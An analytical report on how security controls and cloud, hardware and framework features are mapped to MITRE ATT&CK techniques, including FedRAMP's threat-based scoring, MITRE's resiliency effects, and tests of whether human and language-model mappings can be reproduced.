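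Product entries can also include practical details. For Windows logon scripts, the SP 800-53 mapping lists only Remote Access and Least Functionality, without explaining how either would help. Azure's File Integrity Monitoring has a Partial detection grade for the same sub-technique. The Center notes that it may detect changes to the Windows registry and that it scans at least once an hour, so an administrator can judge whether that is often enough.

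A product mapping is useful only to customers of that product. A company that uses AWS, Google Cloud and its own servers needs two mappings, and neither covers its own servers. Some features also cost extra. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365 Microsoft Entra ID Capability Group* grades Conditional Access, which sets rules for who can log in from where, as Partial for protection against the misuse of valid accounts. It adds that some of the settings may require Entra ID P2, a more expensive license. Many customers have not bought the feature or configured it well, but the grade describes what it can do once they have.

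Products also change much faster than catalogs. Within two weeks in 2026, AWS retired two GuardDuty findings and added three that report changes to sensitive system files. The Center's mapping predates all five updates.

Nor can a company add the grades up. Significant doesn't correspond to any percentage of attacks stopped, and two Partials don't make a Significant, particularly if both features miss the same attacks. A Significant for detection may also be worth less than a Partial for protection if nobody reads the alerts at night. (FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, has scored SP 800-53 controls too, so grades aren't unique to product mappings.)

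### The Intel vPro mapping

The vPro mapping covers PCs, not clouds. Bergeron (2025), in *Stacked Defense from the Hardware Up*, explains that security staff often don't know what the chips in their machines can do. The Center mapped Intel hardware features paired with software that uses them, either Windows 11 with Microsoft Defender or CrowdStrike Falcon, a security product that watches for attacks on individual computers.

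In one combination, Falcon uses Intel's Threat Detection Technology to scan memory for malicious code, which accounts for more than 90 techniques and sub-techniques. In another, Windows Hello stores login keys in protected hardware, which removes the need for many passwords and helps against more than 20 techniques and sub-techniques. Bergeron puts the total at over 230 mappings, while the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists 261 on its website, 133 of them under Advanced Threat Protection.

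The Center included Windows and Falcon features only if they depend on the hardware, so a technique with no entry may still have a good defense in ordinary Windows software.

The comments are long, but they often don't explain the grade. BitLocker, which encrypts a PC's disk, gets Partial for protection against Brute Force. The relevant part of the comment is that the hardware limits guesses at the PIN that unlocks the disk. This helps if someone steals a laptop, but not if attackers are password spraying a company's cloud accounts. The Center pasted most of the same text into other BitLocker entries, including one for Unsecured Credentials, so the reader has to work out which sentences apply.

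### What the grades are based on

Analysts assign the grades using vendors' documentation and their own judgment. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Security Stack Mappings* describes the Microsoft 365 project as a review of Microsoft's documentation. The Center's method does not include attacking a test system to see whether a feature works.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense is often frank about these limits. It gave Cognito a "conservative" Partial for protecting cloud accounts because Amazon hadn't published enough detail about how the feature works. The Center's first Azure mapping, *Microsoft Azure Security Control Mappings to MITRE ATT&CK®*, notes that Microsoft doesn't document how one alert identifies unusual locations. Another entry covers a feature that Microsoft was still testing with customers. These comments are among the most useful parts of the data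 because they identify grades that a customer should check.

Other comments contain no reasoning. Azure's File Integrity Monitoring gets Minimal for Hijack Execution Flow and Partial for Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, and in both cases the Center writes only that the feature can detect the technique. Some grades also depart from the rubric. The same feature gets Minimal for AppInit DLLs, a way of loading malicious code into Windows programs, because monitoring it could cause many false alarms. Under the rubric, poor accuracy alone should lead to Partial.

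The companies behind the products also help to pay for the work. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report*, its participants fund the research program and collaborate in developing all of its research. Each project has its own group of participants:

- For the first Azure mapping, the Center compiled the list of controls with input from Microsoft and other members. Part of the list came from Microsoft's own security benchmark (Microsoft's *MITRE ATT&CK® mappings released for built-in Azure security controls* (2021)).
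- Google describes its mapping as the product of a research partnership with the Center.
- The participants in the vPro mapping were Intel, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and AttackIQ. Moon, Spurlock and Sherwood, in *CrowdStrike and Intel Partner with MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense*, call CrowdStrike and Intel "key research sponsors".
- Microsoft is one of seven members supporting the program that keeps the mappings current, according to Bergeron. The first update was to the mapping for AWS, its biggest cloud competitor, and Amazon is not among the seven.

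The Center calls the Microsoft 365 results "independent assessments", which is too strong for a project based on a vendor's description of its own product, at an organization that the vendor helps to fund. But there is little sign that Microsoft's funding improved its scores. The Azure data contain many Minimal scores, some with blunt explanations. For instance, the Center says that File Integrity Monitoring would miss most attempts to steal passwords from the operating system. The documentation is probably the greater risk, because vendors describe what their features are meant to catch and have little reason to publish what they miss.

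### What vendors claim

Vendors tend to omit the grades from their publicity. Microsoft announced in 2021 that Azure's controls have "broad ATT&CK technique coverage", without saying how much of that coverage was graded Minimal. Intel invites readers to look up "all 150 techniques & sub-techniques" in the vPro mapping. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends that customers typically consider features graded Partial or Significant, so a total that includes features graded Minimal overstates what the Center would advise them to use.

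A sales brief from Dell goes further and says that Intel and CrowdStrike "validated" over 93 ATT&CK mitigations. ATT&CK has only 44 mitigations, so Dell presumably means techniques. "Validated" is also misleading because it suggests a test, which the Center's method doesn't include.

Other vendor figures are unrelated to the Center's work. Microsoft Sentinel, which collects a company's security logs and searches them for attacks, displays ATT&CK as a grid showing how many detection rules are active for each technique (Microsoft). The count doesn't measure the quality of the rules, so a technique with ten poor rules would look better covered than one with a single good rule.

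*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, examined this kind of coverage in three commercial products. Endpoint detection products watch individual computers for attacks, mostly by applying rules that the vendor writes and labels with ATT&CK techniques. The study compared the labels on rules collected in October 2022 with the 191 techniques in ATT&CK v11.

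| Product | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |

Many of these rules were for events of low or medium risk, which busy analysts are likely to ignore. Excluding them reduced coverage to 25 or 26 percent. The rules were also unevenly spread across techniques. Carbon Black had 142 for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted Windows program, while about a tenth of the techniques in each product had only one rule. The three products together covered only four of the nine exfiltration techniques.

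Fifty-three of the techniques weren't covered by any of the products. Virkud and colleagues concluded from ATT&CK's descriptions that many of these can't be turned into useful rules. Some look too much like normal activity, some take place on systems that the products don't monitor, and others can't be detected without knowledge of the particular company. So if a vendor claims 100 percent coverage, its product probably raises many false alarms.

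The researchers also looked at 37 specific threats, such as individual malicious programs, for which at least two products had rules. Vendors often gave different technique labels to rules that detected the same behavior, and the researchers considered the labels equally valid. Two products could therefore detect a threat equally well but be listed as covering different techniques. Products listed as covering the same technique may also catch different attacks.

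This study examined only the labels on rules and did not test whether the rules work. MITRE's product evaluations come closer to such a test. MITRE imitates the methods of a known group of attackers and records what each vendor's product detects. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) analyzed three of these evaluations. Products improved over the years, but their visibility into a given technique varied greatly between evaluations. In the evaluation based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, for example, two command-and-control techniques had low scores across the products. According to the paper, results vary because attackers can carry out the same technique in completely different ways, each requiring a different kind of detection, so techniques are "still too coarse-grained" to measure detection coverage.

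The Center's grades have this problem too. An attacker can copy files from cloud storage with a stolen password, through a hacked server that has permission to read them, or from a bucket accidentally made public. GuardDuty might easily detect one of these and miss another, but its single grade for T1530 covers all three. Nobody appears to have published a test of the Center's cloud grades against simulated attacks. A customer can run a small one by attacking a test account with a tool such as Pacu, a free program for exploiting misconfigured AWS accounts, and seeing which alerts arrive.

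Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of them to promote their results in MITRE's evaluations. The advertisements report overall figures, although MITRE's guidelines recommend studying the detailed results.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix

In January 2026 the Center released a cloud mapping that isn't tied to a vendor. It covers the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), the Cloud Security Alliance's catalog of controls for both cloud providers and their customers. The alliance, an industry nonprofit, worked on the project with Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Fortinet (MITRE (2026)).

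Bergeron and Bah (2026), in *Cloud Security Built with ATT&CK*, describe a method similar to the one used for SP 800-53. Analysts also used the CCM's implementation guidance, which is more specific than the controls. For example, AIS-05 requires automated security testing of applications, and its guidance recommends scanning for passwords left in the code and for flaws in third-party software. The Center maps AIS-05 to up to 20 techniques and sub-techniques, including attacks through compromised software dependencies.

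The general scope rules are nearly the same too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CSA CCM Mapping Scope* omits four of the CCM's 17 domains: audit, governance, incident management, and change control and configuration management. The last omission is surprising because Configuration Management is the second-largest family in the SP 800-53 mapping, but the Center treats the CCM's version as procedural. A company that ranked controls by technique count would therefore find configuration near the top for SP 800-53, while the CCM ranking would lack a whole domain on the subject. The scope table also marks Human Resources as in scope but explains that its controls are not applicable, and the data include 11 entries for it.

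Published counts for the CCM mappings differ. Bergeron and Bah report more than 900 mappings and more than 200 in-scope controls across 17 domains. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's website lists 792 mappings for 57 controls in 13 domains. The figures of 200 and 17 presumably describe the whole CCM, since the Center's own rules exclude four domains. The reason the mapping totals differ is unclear. Identity and Access Management has the most entries, 249, followed by Infrastructure Security with 130.

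The entries have no grades. Each one lists the technique as one the control "mitigates" and includes a comment with the Center's reasoning. Some comments are specific, such as the one on how blocking malicious requests can stop attackers from running commands through a cloud provider's interface. Others are boilerplate. IAM-16, Authorization Mechanisms, has the same two sentences for at least 40 techniques and sub-techniques, including encrypting files for ransom, deleting emails to hide evidence, and creating new virtual machines. Those sentences describe the control's requirement of approval and authorization for access, which is relevant to all of these in some way but doesn't distinguish between them.

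The lack of grades matters because the Cloud Security Alliance wants the mapping to help companies express how much risk a CCM control reduces. Skoutaris (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Cloud Security Controls and Adversary Behaviors*, complains that they have no systematic way to do this, and a yes-or-no mapping doesn't give them one. The Center calls the mapping a "quantifiable demonstration" of what the controls can do, but a company can use it only to count techniques.

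The mapping may still become influential because the alliance plans to build it into the CCM and the questionnaire that cloud providers fill in about their security. A customer worried about a particular technique could then look up the relevant controls and ask the provider about those first.

### ATT&CK versions

| Mapping | First ATT&CK version | Latest ATT&CK version | Graded entries |
|---|---|---|---|
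| AWS | 9.0 | 16.1 | Yes |
| Azure | 8.2 | 16.1 | Yes |
| Google Cloud | 10.0 | 16.1 | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 | 14.1 | 16.1 | Yes |
| Intel vPro | 15.1 | 15.1 | Yes |
| Cloud Controls Matrix | 17.1 | 17.1 | No |

The Microsoft 365 update, from July 2025, is the most recent of the four that use v16.1 (Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *M365*). All six mappings are at least three major versions behind v20, and some were already out of date when published. MITRE released v9 while the Center was working on the first Azure mapping, but the Center stayed with v8. The Cloud Controls Matrix mapping came out three months after v18 but uses an earlier version.

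A company that uses several clouds can compare the four v16.1 mappings directly. To add the vPro or Cloud Controls Matrix entries, it first has to convert the technique numbers to a common version. Anyone working from a current incident report has to convert the numbers in all six mappings. For example, GuardDuty's Partial grade for detecting attempts to disable security tools is still listed under the old number, T1562.

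## Government mappings that score what a control does

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense grades product features, but its SP 800-53 mapping still records only whether a control maps to a technique. Two US government projects have recorded more detail. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, gave each control a numerical score against ATT&CK and consulted the scores when it revised its baselines. This is the closest precedent for deriving a baseline from ATT&CK. MITRE, working for NIST and an Air Force laboratory, instead recorded the kind of effect a control might have on an attacker.

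### How FedRAMP calculated a score

A 2017 government study concluded that FedRAMP could make its authorizations more flexible if it had a defensible way to decide which controls matter most. FedRAMP then developed a method with CISA and explained it in *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022). The method comes from .govCAR, a CISA program that scores federal agencies' defenses against a list of attackers' actions. CISA had modeled .govCAR on a similar Defense Department program.

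The team first scored Revision 4 of SP 800-53 against a list of more than 200 techniques from the National Security Agency, which took almost a year. Then NIST published Revision 5, the NSA's list was no longer current, and the team started again with ATT&CK v8.2. The method has four steps:

1. The team fills in the blanks that NIST leaves in many controls. It looked at the values that federal agencies commonly use and settled on one for each blank. FedRAMP can do this because it sets requirements for cloud providers. Its scores therefore don't have to allow for blanks that each organization fills in differently.
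2. The team splits each control into its lettered parts and separates those that do something from those that only define or document something.
3. Experts grade how well the control protects against, detects and responds to each technique. The main grades are Significant, Moderate and Limited. The experts exchange opinions and arguments until they reach a consensus, a form of the Delphi method. At least 15 people took part, from CISA, two other federal agencies and their contractors, including MITRE.
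4. The team combines the three grades, multiplies the result by a figure for how common the technique is, and adds up the results for all techniques. The total is the control's protection value.

The protection value is the sum over all techniques t of H(t) × [0.4 P(t) + 0.3 D(t) + 0.3 R(t)]. P, D and R are the points for protection, detection and response, and H is the technique's "heat map" value.

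FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Controls Scoring*, a guide to the published data, says that H is higher for more prevalent techniques. The data include a count, based on threat intelligence, of how often attackers have used each technique. This improves on coverage, which ignores frequency.

The weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 also make a big difference. In this invented example, Significant is worth three points, the common technique has an H of 3 and the rare one has an H of 1:

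| Control | Common technique | Rare technique | Protection value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Protect: Significant | Protect: Significant | 4.8 |
| Alarm | Detect and Respond: Significant | No effect | 5.4 |

The alarm outranks the lock, although the lock gives strong protection against both techniques and the alarm prevents neither. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the lock would score 7.2 and the alarm 3.6. FedRAMP lists its weights without explaining how it chose them.

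### Where the scores came from

The published spreadsheet has 474 columns of control scores, and the team counted 686 tactic-technique pairs. That makes about 325,000 combinations, each with up to three grades. There are so many pairs because a technique that belongs to several tactics appears once under each. Valid Accounts, the use of stolen or misused logins, belonged to four tactics in v8.2, so a control that helps against it presumably gets credit four times.

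The team could not discuss 325,000 combinations one by one, so it reused existing work. For base controls that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense had mapped, it started from the Center's December 2020 mapping. Each enhancement inherited its base control's score unless the team saw a reason to change it. For some of the controls that the Center had left out, the team reused the mapping of a similar control, and it scored the rest itself (FedRAMP).

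Many of the scores are therefore copies. The data may also include some of the false pairs that the Center removed after its first release. However, the data include the rationale, conditions and dependencies behind each control's score, which the Center's SP 800-53 mapping lacks.

FedRAMP's example, AC-2 (Account Management), shows how coarse the scores can be. Eight of its 11 parts have a value of 63.25 and the other three have 20.63. The part on deciding which account types to allow has the same value as the part on creating and disabling accounts. The team adds each distinct value only once, so the total for AC-2 is 83.88, as if it had two parts.

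### The highest scores

*Threat-Based Methodology*, a blog series by Devo, which sells log analysis software, reports that CM-6 (Configuration Settings) scored highest, at 208.86. AU-6, which requires an organization to review its audit logs, and five of its enhancements tied for second at 206.65 (Devo). The eighth control scored 28.56 points lower, and the lowest score was zero (Devo).

The result for CM-6 was expected, since it also came second in Rahman and Williams's ranking and its closest CIS equivalent came first in the Community Defense Model. Rahman and Williams found no techniques for AU-6 because the Center had left out its whole family as detection only. FedRAMP gives detection and response a combined 60 percent of the weight, which moves AU-6 up to second place. The Center and FedRAMP used nearly the same version of ATT&CK, and the difference comes from whether they counted detection.

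The identical scores are also suspicious. AU-6(6) requires an organization to combine its audit logs with information from physical monitoring, such as records of who entered a building. This could help catch an employee who copies files in the server room, but it is much less useful against a remote attacker. AU-6(6) presumably inherited its score from AU-6, so the top seven places represent only two assessments, one of which accounts for six of the places.

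### What the scores decided in the baselines

FedRAMP says it used the scores to "inform" its Rev. 5 baselines. Brian Conrad, then its acting director, explained how at an event in May 2022, MeriTalk reported. FedRAMP started from NIST's Low, Moderate and High baselines, and the Joint Authorization Board, its main governing body at the time, usually added controls for cloud providers. The team used the scores to see which of these additions were effective.

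The table shows how many controls this could have affected. Cooper's *FedRAMP Seeks Feedback on Draft Rev. 5 Baselines* (2021) gives the number of additions in the draft. The sizes of NIST's baselines are the draft totals in InfusionPoints' *FedRAMP NIST 800-53 Revision 5 Deep Dive* minus those additions. The final totals are from FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Transition Overview* (2023).

| | Low | Moderate | High |
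|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's baseline | 149 | 287 | 370 |
| FedRAMP's additions, 2021 draft | 1 | 17 | 22 |
| FedRAMP's additions, 2023 final version | 7 | 36 | 40 |
| Final total | 156 | 323 | 410 |

FedRAMP kept every control in NIST's baselines, however low it scored. It added controls that were new since Rev. 4 only if NIST had added them first. The scores could therefore do little more than help FedRAMP decide which of its own earlier additions to keep. CM-6 and AU-6 were already in all three NIST baselines, so their high scores did not affect whether FedRAMP included them.

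Between the draft and the final version, the additions rose from 22 to 40 in the High baseline and from one to seven in the Low baseline. If FedRAMP used the scores to choose the 22 additions in the High draft, it probably added at least 18 of the final 40 for other reasons. FedRAMP had asked for public comments on the draft, and the Joint Authorization Board had to approve the result. FedRAMP's *Rev. 5 Baselines Have Been Approved and Released!* (2023) mentions closer alignment with NIST but not the threat scores.

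The scores may have had more influence on what FedRAMP dropped. FedRAMP removed 60 controls from its High baseline when it moved from Rev. 4 to Rev. 5, and 28 of these became part of other controls, according to the compliance firm RISCPoint (2023). FedRAMP could have dropped the other 32 because of low scores, though it may have had other reasons for some of them.

Judgment therefore decided most of the baseline. At least 90 percent of the High baseline came straight from NIST, which didn't derive it from ATT&CK. For the rest, FedRAMP could consult scores, but the grades and weights behind them were expert judgments. Only the frequency of each technique came from counting real events.

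FedRAMP also hoped assessors could use the scores to concentrate on controls above a certain value. Its data include a cut line at the 20th percentile, which always puts about a fifth of the controls below it, even if every control is useful. *FedRAMP Plans to Apply CISA's .govCAR Method to Other Authorization Aspects* (Edwards, 2021) reports that, as of October 2021, FedRAMP planned to apply the method to eight other parts of its authorization process.

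### FedRAMP 20x and GovRAMP

FedRAMP has since changed direction. Its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) describes the 20x program as "a wide-scale rearchitecture" and calls existing Rev. 5 certifications legacy. On June 24, 2026, FedRAMP released a consolidated set of rules, and it has moved its Rev. 5 documents to a legacy section of its website (FedRAMP).

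Under 20x, cloud providers demonstrate "key security indicators", which are statements of security results, and FedRAMP wants as much of the evidence as possible to come from automated checks. This process doesn't appear to use the protection values.

Rev. 5 is still in use. In April 2026 FedRAMP proposed new wording for its additional requirements in five control families (FedRAMP). It also proposed a temporary route to Rev. 5 certification for providers that had already made substantial progress (the law firm Wiley, *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*).

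The scores have lasted longer at GovRAMP, a nonprofit that runs a similar program for state and local governments. Its Security Snapshot, an early check on a cloud provider's progress, has used ATT&CK protection values since January 2024. It selects controls with the highest values from an existing list of minimum requirements and weights the provider's result by those values (GovRAMP). AWS tells its customers that CM-6 and SI-3 (Malicious Code Protection) carry more weight than other controls, so a provider that wants a better result quickly has a reason to start with those two.

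In May 2025 GovRAMP added a status called Core, which requires a provider to implement 60 SP 800-53 controls that GovRAMP selected using ATT&CK. ATT&CK influenced this selection more directly than it influenced FedRAMP's baselines. But the 60 controls also align with the Moderate baseline, so GovRAMP, too, used ATT&CK to set priorities within an existing list.

### Effects on an attacker

MITRE's other project starts from cyber resiliency, the ability of a system to keep working during an attack and recover from it. NIST's SP 800-160 Volume 2 identifies the SP 800-53 controls that support this, and Bodeau and colleagues mapped them to ATT&CK v9. Their entries have no scores. Each one names the effects that a control could have on a technique, using a fixed vocabulary with five main effects:

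| Effect | Meaning | A question that a test could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Steer the attacker away from real targets | Does the attacker go after the decoy? |
| Preclude | Keep the attack from having any impact | Does the technique ever succeed? |
| Impede | Make the attack slower, harder or more confined | How much longer does it take with the control in place? |
| Limit | Reduce the damage or how long it lasts | Are the systems working again within the required time? |
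| Expose | Reveal the attack or information about it | Do the defenders notice? |

Each main effect has narrower forms. Impede, for example, includes delay, which makes the attack take longer, and exert, which makes it take more effort. Bodeau and colleagues point out that the Center's mapping doesn't distinguish between preclude, impede and limit.

The distinction matters when an organization chooses controls. An online service that expects attackers to flood it with traffic may care most about controls that limit an attack, because it needs to recover quickly. An organization with secret data it rarely needs may prefer controls that preclude an attack, even if they slow its systems down.

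Readers can also use the vocabulary to look up controls by effect. For Impact, the tactic that includes destroying data and disrupting systems, Bodeau and colleagues list 22 controls that could shorten the disruption, including CP-9 (System Backup). Fifteen of the 22 are enhancements, which the Center's mapping leaves out.

### Drive-by Compromise in the mapping

In Drive-by Compromise (T1189), an attacker uses a website to break into the computers of people who visit it. Like the Center, Bodeau and colleagues start from ATT&CK's mitigations. One is Exploit Protection (M1050), which covers tools that block or detect attempts to exploit software flaws.

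They then ask whether the mitigation is routine security practice or supports cyber resiliency for this particular technique. They decide that it supports resiliency in two ways, and find a control for each:

- AC-4(8) filters information as it moves between systems, according to the organization's security policy. It can delay the attacker and force more work, because the malicious content has to get through the filter.
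- IR-4(13) has the organization analyze suspicious behavior. It can detect the attack and also force the attacker to work harder, presumably to avoid notice.

The Center's scope rules exclude both, so its mapping could at most list AC-4 for this technique, without saying what the control does.

Bodeau and colleagues make this judgment separately for each technique. They treat ATT&CK's Audit mitigation as standard practice against Scheduled Task/Job, but as a resiliency measure against malicious browser extensions. This should reduce the copying common in the Center's data. They also add their own mitigations to ATT&CK's, based partly on its detection advice. However, the mapping doesn't distinguish between sub-techniques, so it can't separate password guessing from password cracking.

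They also say that nobody should select every control in the mapping. Some resiliency measures interfere with each other. For example, regularly wiping servers and rebuilding them from a clean copy removes any malware but can also destroy the records that monitoring relies on. A coverage figure can't reflect this conflict, because adding a control never lowers the figure.

### Why the entries are hypotheses

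Bodeau and colleagues call the potential effects "testable hypotheses" because they come from engineering analysis, not observed attacks. The effects depend on how an organization implements and uses the control.

The entry for AC-4(8), for example, predicts a delay. A tester could set up two otherwise identical networks, one with the filter and one without, and send the same malicious web content to both. If the attack takes just as long on both networks, the prediction is wrong for that filter and that attack. One failure wouldn't disprove the entry in general, since another filter might work, but repeated failures would be good reason to remove it. The Exert effect is harder to test, because the tester has to measure how much extra work a skilled attacker would need.

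MITRE made the mapping for an Air Force Research Laboratory software tool that helps engineers choose controls. The laboratory planned to add small scripts that carry out ATT&CK techniques, so that engineers could run such tests. Nobody appears to have published any results yet, so an entry in this mapping has no more experimental support than one in the Center's.

### What the extra detail costs

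Both projects took a lot of work. FedRAMP's first round of scoring lasted almost a year, and the second was manageable only because the team could reuse the Center's mapping. MITRE's report runs to about 300 pages, although it also covers industrial control systems. More detailed entries also take more work to recheck when ATT&CK changes. The two mappings use v8.2 and v9, which are twelve and eleven major versions behind v20.

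FedRAMP's scores give a manager a ranked list, which MITRE's effects don't, but the scores look more precise than they are. The gap of about 1 percent between CM-6 and AU-6 comes from three-level grades and unexplained weights, and slightly different weights could easily reverse it. FedRAMP's evidence about how often attackers use a technique also doesn't measure how often a control stops it. *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats*, an academic paper on a similar scoring method, presents the method as a proof of concept and leaves the question of how well common protections work to future research.

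MITRE's effects are less convenient for setting a budget, since there is no obvious way to compare a control that delays an attack with one that exposes it. They are more useful to a company willing to run its own tests, because a protection value of 206.65 doesn't predict anything its engineers could check. With MITRE's effects, the engineers could take the few entries for the technique they fear most and check each predicted effect on their own systems.

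## Tests of whether mappings can be reproduced

Testing MITRE's predicted effects would require a network and someone to attack it. An easier test, which works for any mapping, is to have a second analyst or a program map the same two catalogs and then compare the tables. If the tables differ widely, a list of controls derived from one of them depends on who made that table. If they match, the mapping is at least reproducible, although two analysts can make the same mistake.

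### Agreement between people

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense doesn't appear to have published a figure for how often its analysts agree. Its four-step method for SP 800-53 has no step in which a second analyst repeats the work independently.

The closest figure comes from a different mapping, which links ATT&CK techniques to the 73 tasks in P-SSCRM, the framework that merges ten sets of supply chain guidance. Laurie Williams's group at North Carolina State University, which also produced the 2022 ranking of SP 800-53 controls, created this mapping. For an update in August 2026, two researchers separately judged 437 candidate pairs and disagreed on 26. *Your ATs to Ts* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.85.

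Kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ). A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Correcting for chance matters here because the exercise added only 79 pairs to the mapping, and two people who mostly answer no will often agree by chance. The researchers agreed on 94 percent of the pairs, and their kappa of 0.85 implies that chance alone would have produced about 60 percent agreement.

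The score is high, but the task was easier than creating a mapping from scratch. The group had already narrowed more than 4,000 candidates to these 437, keeping pairs that its reading of attack reports supported and that at least one other strategy had found. (The rule may have been looser in practice, because *Closing the Chain*, the group's earlier paper, counts only 296 pairs from the reports.) Both researchers also worked in the same group with the same written guidance. The Center's analysts start from two whole catalogs and have to think of the pairs themselves, so two of them could easily agree on any pair they were shown and still produce different tables.

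The group's earlier work came closer to that harder task. Two authors independently judged 150 randomly chosen pairs, then negotiated until they agreed, but didn't report how often they disagreed at first.

### A program that suggests techniques for each control

In *Enhancing RMF and ATT&CK Mapping Accuracy through Sentence-BERT and Mitigation Parameters Integration*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the Center's SP 800-53 mapping by machine. They did this because South Korea's defense ministry has prioritized a risk management process for weapon systems since 2024, and mapping that process's controls by hand is slow.

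Sentence-BERT is a type of language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers compared four methods:

- Direct similarity compares the text of each control with the description of each technique.
- Re-ranking takes the best candidates from direct similarity and has a second model read each control and technique together.
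- The mitigation chain compares controls with ATT&CK's 44 mitigations, then follows ATT&CK's own links from mitigations to techniques.
- The combination adds the scores from direct similarity and the mitigation chain.

The mitigation chain is close to what the Center's analysts did. Its advantage is that a control and a mitigation both describe a defense, while a control about "establishing a policy" shares few words with a description of an attack. But a control matched to a broad mitigation gets mapped to every technique that ATT&CK links to that mitigation.

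Each method suggested up to five techniques for each of 1,189 controls and enhancements. A suggestion counted as correct if the pair was in the Center's mapping for ATT&CK v10.1.

| Method | Controls with suggestions | Controls with a correct suggestion | Standard recall | "Recall@restricted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct similarity | 1,189 | 428 | 1.7% | 0.36 |
| Re-ranking | 1,189 | 451 | 1.8% | 0.38 |
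| Mitigation chain | 419 | 247 | 1.0% | 0.59 |
| Combination | 1,189 | 880 | 2.1% | 0.74 |

Recall is the share of the pairs in the answer key that a method finds. The headline result is 0.74, in the last column, which Lee and colleagues define as recall on the controls for which a method made suggestions. But the combination made suggestions for all 1,189 controls, so this restriction excludes none of them, and by the paper's formula the figure should equal standard recall, which is about 2 percent.

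The 0.74 is 880 divided by 1,189, and the other three figures in the column are calculated the same way. They show the share of controls that got at least one correct suggestion among five. This is a reasonable measure, but it isn't recall. The 2022 study lists 120 techniques for SI-4, and a method that found only one of them would get full credit.

Even as a hit rate, the 0.74 is hard to believe. If 880 controls each had a correct suggestion, the method found at least 880 correct pairs. If those were only 2.11 percent of the answer key, the key had at least 41,700 pairs, but the Center's mapping has about 5,000. The Center also mapped only about 100 controls and left out enhancements, so no method could make correct suggestions for 880 controls. Perhaps the scoring program gave each enhancement the pairs of its base control, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

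If the recall column is right and the hit counts are wrong, the combination found roughly 100 correct pairs out of a possible 500 or so (five suggestions for each of about 100 mapped controls). That would be a modest result and a small gain over direct similarity. These figures are from the February 2026 preprint, and the journal *Electronics* has since published a version of the paper.

A smaller problem is that the programs chose from the techniques in ATT&CK v14.1, so any suggestion of a technique added after v10.1 counted as an error, even if it was sensible.

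### A program that suggests controls for each technique

In *SMSI*, Radaideh and Khreis (2026) describe their program, which works in the other direction, starting from a system's design. The program, a course project at the University of Ottawa, looks up known flaws in the system's software, predicts which techniques those flaws allow, and recommends SP 800-53 controls. Their example is an invented hospital gateway that connects medical devices to the cloud.

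To test the last stage, they set aside 94 of the 470 techniques and sub-techniques that have controls in the Center's mapping. For each of the 94, several language models ranked the SP 800-53 controls by how well the texts matched.

| Model | Mean reciprocal rank | Correct control ranked first | Correct control in top five | Correct control in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.179 | 3% | 34% | 40% |
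| MiniLM, a general-purpose model | 0.124 | 4% | 18% | 28% |
| SecureBERT, trained on security texts | 0.582 | 45% | 76% | 80% |
| SecureBERT after further training on the Center's pairs | 0.239 | 13% | 37% | 50% |

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first correct control. If the first correct controls for three techniques are in positions 1, 2 and 5, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and their mean is 0.57. The measure ignores every correct control after the first.

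SecureBERT clearly beats the other models, including MiniLM, which Lee and colleagues used for their text comparisons. It is less clear whether 80 percent in the top ten is a good result, because the Center maps about 11 controls to a typical technique and only one of them has to appear.

If a program put SI-4 first for every technique, without reading anything, its first choice would be right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for SecureBERT. Open Security Architecture's copy of the Center's mapping lists 375 techniques and sub-techniques under SI-4, about 80 percent of 470. The counts may come from slightly different versions, but the gap between 80 and 45 percent is much too large for that to matter. Radaideh and Khreis don't report this comparison. Future tests of this kind should include it, because otherwise a program can score well just by learning which controls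 the Center uses most.

They also report a precision of 1.0 for looking up controls directly in the Center's mapping. Precision is the share of suggestions that are correct. Here the suggestions and the correct answers both come from that mapping, so the score had to be 1.0.

The finished program also relies mostly on the lookup. It scores each pair as 0.72 × (1 if the Center lists the pair, otherwise 0) + 0.28 × (text similarity), so a listed pair scores at least 0.72 and an unlisted pair at most 0.28. For any technique that the Center has mapped, the program therefore ranks the Center's controls first and uses text similarity only to order them.

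### When an error is a discovery

Both tests score results against the Center's mapping, which has gaps. Lee and colleagues list five high-scoring suggestions that count as errors because the mapping lacks those technique-control pairs. Four are for SI-7(10), which protects the firmware that starts a computer, and the fifth is for SI-7(9), which requires a check of the boot process. The suggested techniques include Firmware Corruption and Pre-OS Boot, in which an attacker plants code that runs before the operating system.

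These are good suggestions. They count as errors only because the Center's scope rules exclude control enhancements such as SI-7(10).

Lee and colleagues recognize the problem and sort such cases into valid pairs that the key lacks, pairs that come from an overly broad mitigation, and pairs that merely share words such as "access". The score is the same for all three, so only someone who reads the control and the technique can tell them apart.

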